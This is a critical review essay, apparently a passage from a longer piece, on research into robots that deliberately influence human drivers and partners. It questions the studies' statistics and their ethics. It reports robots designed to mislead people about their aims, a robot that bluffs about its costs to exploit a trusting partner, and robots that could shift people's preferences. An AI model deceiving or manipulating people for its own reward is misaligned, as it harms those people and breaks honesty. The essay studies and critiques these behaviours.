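The 2025 paper also presents a simplification called One-Step, in which the robot considers only one revision of its beliefs. Here $z$ is the person's reward and $\phi$ is the person's estimate of the robot's reward. The robot maximizes its usual reward plus a weighted bonus for the entropy of $\phi$, which is essentially the belief-entropy formula again. The fixed bonus assumes that the person's uncertainty will lead to more reward later. It does not follow from looking one step ahead alone, because a planner would value that uncertainty only if it did increase later reward.

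The evidence for One-Step is the 2022 drone study under a new name, with the same 11 people and statistics. The 2025 paper includes results from the earlier one, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. They have therefore interpreted a single experiment in two ways, and the second account is not a replication.

### Simulations of the full framework

Solving the MOMDP exactly is rarely practical, so Sagheb and colleagues used POMCPOW, an approximate solver that samples possible values of the hidden variables and simulates the results of each action.

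Their first simulation compared the full method, Unified, with the Stackelberg planner on the highway. The simulated driver began as the follower in a Stackelberg game. It became the leader if the robot car merged too often, by the three-in-six rule above, and went back to following after a crash. Over 100 interactions, the driver made significantly less progress against Unified than against the Stackelberg planner, while the robot had fewer collisions and earned more reward.

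The test suited Unified unusually well. In the car's model, $\phi$ had two possible values, playing first and playing second, and the simulated driver switched between exactly those two roles. A real driver could adapt in a way the model doesn't include.

Another set of simulations compared Unified with RILI on the circle game, overtaking, and reaching for objects. Each task used 50 simulated people, with 100 interactions per person, and Unified influenced them significantly more often in all three. When people changed their reaction rules, RILI had to learn the new ones. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers let both robots see the person's position, which often revealed the person's strategy. The methods still started with different information, since RILI learns how people react from its own experience, while POMCPOW needs a model of people that it can simulate.

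### Twenty people drive with the adaptive car

In the main human test, 20 people, mostly men in their twenties, drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. They shared the road with an autonomous car that used one of three controllers: Stackelberg, Stackelberg with added noise, or Unified. After about five minutes of practice in each setting, each person did 30 interactions per controller on a highway and 30 at an intersection, for a total of 180. The autonomous car's reward was again highest when the human drove slowly and nobody crashed.

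| Measure | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Human's progress | F(1,599) = 97.7; lowest with Unified | F(1,599) = 25.9; lowest with Unified |
| Robot's reward | F(1,599) = 21.0; highest with Unified | F(1,599) = 19.8; highest with Unified |
| Collisions | F(1,599) = 8.6; Unified and noise about equal | F(1,599) = 75.2; fewest with Unified |

In a survey, participants rated the Unified car harder to anticipate than the other two and said they changed their driving more in response to it.

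Sagheb and colleagues had thought that adding plain noise to the car's actions might help by preventing people from anticipating them precisely, but drivers still found ways around it. A likely reason is that a driver only needs to know that the car is about to cut in, not its exact steering angle, and small random errors around a planned merge still look like a merge. Independent errors also tend to cancel out, so over 100 timesteps the car's average action strays from its plan by only about a tenth as much as a typical single action does. The noisy car also still planned for a person who never adapts, so it had no better plan when people changed.

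The F statistics overstate how certain the main results are. Each of the 20 people had 30 interactions, and the 599 degrees of freedom show that the analysis treated these 600 interactions as if they came from 600 people. (Comparing three controllers would normally give 2 as the first degrees-of-freedom value, but a standard conservative correction would produce the reported 1.) In the extreme case where each driver's 30 results were identical, the highway F statistic of 97.7 would shrink to about 3, below the 4.4 needed for significance with 20 people. Real drivers vary between attempts, so the proper value lies between about 3 and 97.7. The survey differences are significant in tests that correctly count 20 people.

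These tests also compare averages across all 30 interactions, so a car that blocked the road more effectively from the first interaction would produce the same pattern whether or not its influence lasted. Sagheb and colleagues base their claim that only Unified kept its influence on how the drivers' paths changed between the start and the end. Testing that change for each controller would have addressed the claim more directly.

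The study also doesn't show which part of Unified helped. Unified differs from the Stackelberg planner in its model of people and in the solver that searches for a plan, and participants also found it less predictable. The most informative comparison would have been the same planner with $\phi$ held fixed, which would isolate the value of expecting people to change. A belief-entropy car would have shown whether unpredictability alone was enough.

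All these experiments involve one robot and one person. The equations extend to groups, but each extra person adds another strategy and another reaction rule for the robot to infer. If each person had ten possible combinations of strategy and rule, a group of three would have 1,000. Sagheb and colleagues say it is not yet clear which simplifications would make this manageable.

### The 2026 follow-up

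Virginia Tech's *Publications* page lists no paper presented as a replication of the drone or driving studies. The closest follow-up is BAIT, the 2026 controller from Mun and colleagues. It replaces the full search over beliefs with a forecast that needs less computation. It plans each step in about 0.11 seconds, which was fast enough to run on a real electric vehicle merging in front of a human driver.

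In simulation, BAIT's most unpredictable setting and a belief-entropy Stackelberg car held drivers back equally well, and both beat the standard planner. But Mun and colleagues had used the earlier findings to design the simulated driver, which became cautious when it was very uncertain about the car and aggressive when its uncertainty stayed low. The test was therefore unlikely to favour a predictable car.

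Mun and colleagues' study with people is more informative. Thirty participants each did 20 merges with three versions of BAIT. They made more progress over time with the transparent version, while an unpredictable version and one that switched between the two styles held them back. This is new evidence that people exploit a car they can predict. But the transparent car was also designed to signal that it would give way, so people may have gained because it was accommodating rather than predictable. Mun and colleagues separated the two only in simulation, where a predictable but assertive car did no better than the accommodating one. They did not retest the drone controller, the belief-entropy Stackelberg car or Unified with people.

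On a seven-point scale, participants gave the unpredictable version a median of 2 for both trust and comfort, compared with 5 for both with the transparent version. The switching version held people back about as well as the unpredictable one and scored 3 for trust.

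## Whose interests a robot's influence serves

People had less trust in the BAIT cars that held them back, but Losey and his co-authors present their work on influence partly as a way to protect people from robots.

### The case for regulating influence

In the 2025 paper, Sagheb and colleagues start from the claim that robots inevitably change the behavior of people near them. Their examples are a car that merges aggressively and makes nearby drivers defensive, and a car that always yields and teaches drivers to be aggressive around it. They add that these effects can do harm if nobody plans for them. Drivers may become more aggressive after a car has cut in front of them many times, just as recommendation systems have changed people's preferences, often to their detriment. They conclude that designers should model how people adapt, and that robots should regulate their influence.

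The bridge experiment at Brown University supports the first claim. A cautious car built to keep out of people's way still changed how they drove, and for the worse by their own account. Cooper and colleagues found that all 16 people in the control group who bullied the cautious car once did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who bullied the retaliating car (p = 0.0016). In the control group, 32% called their own driving fair, while 91% said the car's was.

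But this is influence in a loose sense. Under the lab's definition, a robot influences someone only if its own reward goes up, and the cautious car's reward fell because people took advantage of it. Robots always have side effects, but that doesn't show that they have to steer people for gain.

The claim about harm has less evidence. Drivers in the lab's first study yielded less over time, but the study did not measure whether they became more aggressive towards anyone else. The simulated driver turned aggressive after too many merges because the researchers had programmed it to.

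The conclusion also depends on what "regulate" means. In the 2025 experiments it mostly means keeping the robot's influence strong, though it could also mean keeping the robot's effects within limits that suit the people affected. Sagheb and colleagues predicted that existing methods would "fail to regulate" influence, and their evidence was that drivers made more progress. A driver who learned to get past the car therefore counted as a failure of regulation, even though the experiment's scoring rewarded drivers for getting past.

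A model of how people adapt can help a designer prevent harm, but it can also help a robot get more out of people before they object. In the earlier merging example, the planner that avoided provoking the driver also held the driver back more than the planner that provoked them.

### Adding the person's reward to the robot's

Designers choose the robot's reward, so they could include the person's good in it. The 2025 framework allows this, since the robot's reward and the person's can be identical, opposed or somewhere in between. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), from Losey's time at Stanford, gives an example of how much difference this can make.

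A person and a robot carry plates to a table over two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they can't both carry at once. Both get a point for every plate on the table at the end. Each also loses points for its own carrying, equal to the square of the number of plates multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person doesn't know the robot's multiplier.

The penalty for carrying two plates is four times the penalty for carrying one, so the second plate is worth carrying only if the multiplier is below a third. A trusting person who sees the robot bring one plate concludes that its multiplier is above a third, and fetches two plates on the next turn.

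| What happens | Plates | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot brings two plates on each turn | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot brings one, then the person brings two | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

By misleading the person, the robot gains 0.4 points, while the person loses 2 and the table ends up a plate short. If the robot's reward also included the person's reward, multiplied by a weight $w$, the honest plan would be worth $2.4 + 4w$ and the misleading one $2.8 + 2w$. The honest plan would then be worth more to the robot whenever $w$ was above 0.2.

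Suspicion doesn't always protect the person. Losey and Sadigh also worked out what happens when a fully rational person knows the robot might be bluffing. If this person was already fairly confident that the robot's costs were low, the bluff failed and the robot carried everything. If they had little idea of the robot's costs to begin with, they still ended up with 2 points.

The same remedy helps much less in the lab's driving task. Leaving collisions aside, the person's reward is their speed, $v$, and the robot's is $-v$. Adding the person's reward with weight $w$ gives the robot $-(1-w)v$. If $w$ is below 1, the robot car still gets more reward by slowing the driver. At 1, the driver's speed doesn't affect its reward, and above 1 it gets more reward by helping them go faster. No value of $w$ produces a car that slows people only when they are driving dangerously. The problem doesn't arise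 in a task with a shared reward, such as building a tower together, because anything that raises the robot's reward raises the person's too.

Adding the person's reward also assumes that this reward stays the same. In the 2025 framework, the hidden strategy $z$ can stand for what the person wants, and the robot's actions can change it. Sagheb and colleagues compare this with *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which models AI systems that may alter a user's reward function.

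A driver who wants to be home by six might stop minding being late after weeks behind a slow robot car. The car would then rate poorly by the driver's old preference but well by the new one. If its designers score it by the new one, the car can raise its score by making the driver care less about being late. Sagheb and colleagues criticize the 2024 model on technical grounds, because it holds the rule for how preferences change constant over the long term. A more accurate rule would help a robot predict how the driver's preference will change, but would not settle which preference should count.

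### The speeding driver

The lab's example of a car that merges in front of a speeding driver is the hardest case for a critic of influence. The driver doesn't want to slow down, but slowing down may make other people on the road safer. The driver's objection matters less than an objection to getting home late would, because speeding puts others at risk without their agreement.

The driving studies did not test this case, however, because the car's reward contained no speed limit. Suppose the limit is 30 and someone is driving at 25. A car with the lab's reward gains 15 points at each moment by slowing them to 10, and would gain more if they reversed. A reward that penalised only speeds above the limit would give the car no points for this. The example justifies narrower influence than the experiments used.

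The retaliating car on the bridge was closer to that narrower kind, because it retaliated only against participants who had broken the right-of-way rule. Cooper and colleagues calculated that the car would have maximised its own reward by always taking the bridge first, whoever had the right of way. They chose a more restrained policy, and 85% of the people who drove against it called it fair. The horn also seems to have mattered, since they report that people did not understand why the car was reacting without it. The experiment predates the lab's influence papers, so it is not a response to their approach.

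Another option is to aim influence at safety from the start. Sagheb and colleagues cite Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2025), *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, as using a zero-sum game to learn how to steer people towards safer outcomes. Ravi Pandya and Andrea Bajcsy also co-wrote the 2025 framework paper, so this option comes from the lab's own collaborators. It is easier to defend than slowing people down, since drivers want to avoid a crash and cars are designed to avoid one. A designer would still have to decide how much of someone's time a small gain in safety is worth.

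### Hiding what the robot is trying to do

Belief entropy raises a separate problem, because it works by leaving people unsure whether the robot is trying to avoid collisions. In the 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that designers typically build robots to reveal their intentions, but propose that robots may instead "mislead" people to make the robots' behaviour harder to anticipate. The drone in their experiment did lose points for a collision, so participants were left unsure about something that affected their own safety.

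Legible robots move in ways that make their goals obvious. The usual argument for them is that people can coordinate with a machine they understand. For example, a robot arm might exaggerate its reach so that a partner can tell early which block it is going for.

Losey's lab also builds robots of this kind. In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues, 2025), a robot with an electric knife shows its planned cut on a screen and waits for a worker to approve or redraw it. Its lights turn yellow when a hand comes near. If the hand gets too close, they turn red and the robot stops. After a demonstration, twenty experts in robotics and meat processing tended to prefer this system to the existing alternatives and were less hesitant than before about working beside such robots.

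### When withholding information helps a team

The lab's most careful defence of concealment concerns robots that share a goal with their human partner. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) consider a person who doesn't know whether a robot is "capable" or "confused" (limited in what it can do). They call the robot opaque if the person ends up with the same belief about it in either case.

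In one example, a person and a robot move together along a line from 0 to 2, starting at 0.6. They have five steps, and earn 1 point for finishing at the near block (at 0) or 2 points for finishing at the far block (at 2). The person can move 0.2 per step in either direction. A capable robot can add 0.1 in either direction, but a confused robot can only pull 0.1 towards the near block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

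With a capable robot, the person could cover 1.5 in five steps and reach the far block, but with a confused robot they would cover only 1.1. Committing to the far block is therefore worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, while the near block is worth a certain 1 point. Either type of robot does best by heading for the near block, so the person learns nothing about its abilities.

The result depends on how fast the person learns. The person in this example changes their mind gradually. Someone who could identify the robot from a single move should try the far block for one step. If the robot helped, they could carry on and earn 2 points, and if it pulled the other way, they could still turn back and earn 1. That plan averages 1.2 points, which beats going straight to the near block. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues likewise found that opacity was the best policy more often when people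 learned slowly or the interaction was short.

They then tested the idea with thirty online participants, who shared control of a virtual car for three moves at a time and earned more overall with the opaque version (t(179) = 2.62, p < .05). That test treats six comparisons from each person as independent. The result is close enough to the threshold that even a modest correlation between those comparisons could make it statistically insignificant.

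In the other study, 13 people each built eight towers with a robot arm. They identified the robot's type correctly 48% of the time when it was opaque, no better than guessing, and 75% of the time when it was transparent. They again earned more with the opaque robot (p < .001). Neither study found a clear preference between the two versions.

The scoring in the tower task favoured the opaque robot. The pair gained 0.5 points if they picked matching blocks and lost 0.5 if they didn't, but each tall block added only 0.1. Knowing that the robot could lift tall blocks could therefore add at most 0.2 points a turn, while a mismatch instead of a match lowered the score by about a full point. The opaque robot picked the same block whether or not it could lift tall ones, and Sagheb and colleagues suggest that this consistency made it easier to work with.

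The opaque tower robot hid its abilities but was easy to predict, whereas a belief-entropy robot tries to be hard to predict. The 2023 results also favour transparency as interactions get longer, because the person has more time to use what they learn. They therefore offer little support for concealment over many meetings, even between partners who share a goal. In the driving task, the goals conflict. The 2023 paper makes this distinction too, describing the car and driver in the lab's earlier work as competitors and the car's actions as "misleading".

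### Consent and manipulation

A robot might also mislead someone for that person's own benefit. Losey and Sadigh suggest this for rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do. They asked ten people to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. One version always helped, while the other began by tipping the pendulum over to get the person to take charge.

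People put in more effort with the second robot, but the pendulum stayed up for less time. The robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright, but people's agreement that this was its goal fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, p = .38), so they had little reason to suspect that they had been misled.

In an earlier simulation of a person and a robot pushing a table, a similar trick benefited both. The robot first pulled the table away from the goal, so the person thought it was reluctant to work and pushed harder. But the simulated person's initial estimate of the robot's reluctance averaged about a fiftieth of the true value, so some of the benefit may have come from correcting that mistake.

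A patient could agree beforehand to a robot that sometimes makes exercises harder. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) that such consent is hard to get even when people have been told the facts. They cite an experiment in which participants knew they could quit a dull task at any time, but nearly half gave in when a robot urged them to continue. The paper is about social robots, which use faces, speech and gestures, so its argument applies to the lab's cars and drones only by analogy.

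Their discussion of law applies more directly to traffic, where a driver usually has no chance to agree to anything. They describe tort law, which covers harms outside contracts, as limiting what people may do in order to protect those who haven't consented to the consequences. This principle supports stopping the speeding driver, who endangers others. It also gives that driver some protection against a company whose cars manage other people's speed for its own purposes.

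Berzuk and colleagues also discuss the philosopher John Danaher's view that a robot's worst deception is to conceal an ability it has, because people then let their guard down. For example, a robot might appear to look away while still recording. Belief entropy fits this description only partly. The robot conceals a motive, avoiding collisions, but this probably makes people more cautious. They are less exposed than someone being secretly recorded, though the robot still gains from their mistake.

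Robots can also steer people to learn about them. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot guides someone towards a point where different goals would call for different next moves. For example, pancakes and muffins begin with much the same steps, so a robot helper does better to steer the person to the step where the recipes diverge. The researchers used the method in a cooking task, where knowing the person's goal helps the robot assist them, and in hide-and-seek, where it helps the robot catch them. The two tasks show that the same technique can work for or against the person, though the researchers were not assessing the lab's methods.

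Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that the possible definitions are based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They apply these factors to recommender systems and language models, but the factors can also be applied to the lab's robots. The driving car has an incentive to change people's behaviour, since its reward rises when they slow down. An ordinary merge is not covert, while belief entropy is meant to keep the robot's aims obscure. The harm in the experiments was small, either a lower score in a simulator or some waiting for a drone.

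Intent is the least clear of the four. Sagheb and colleagues deliberately rewarded the car for slowing people down, but nobody programmed RILI to trap its opponent in the circle game by missing on purpose. Carroll and colleagues warn that, without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that AI systems will learn to manipulate even if their designers don't intend it.
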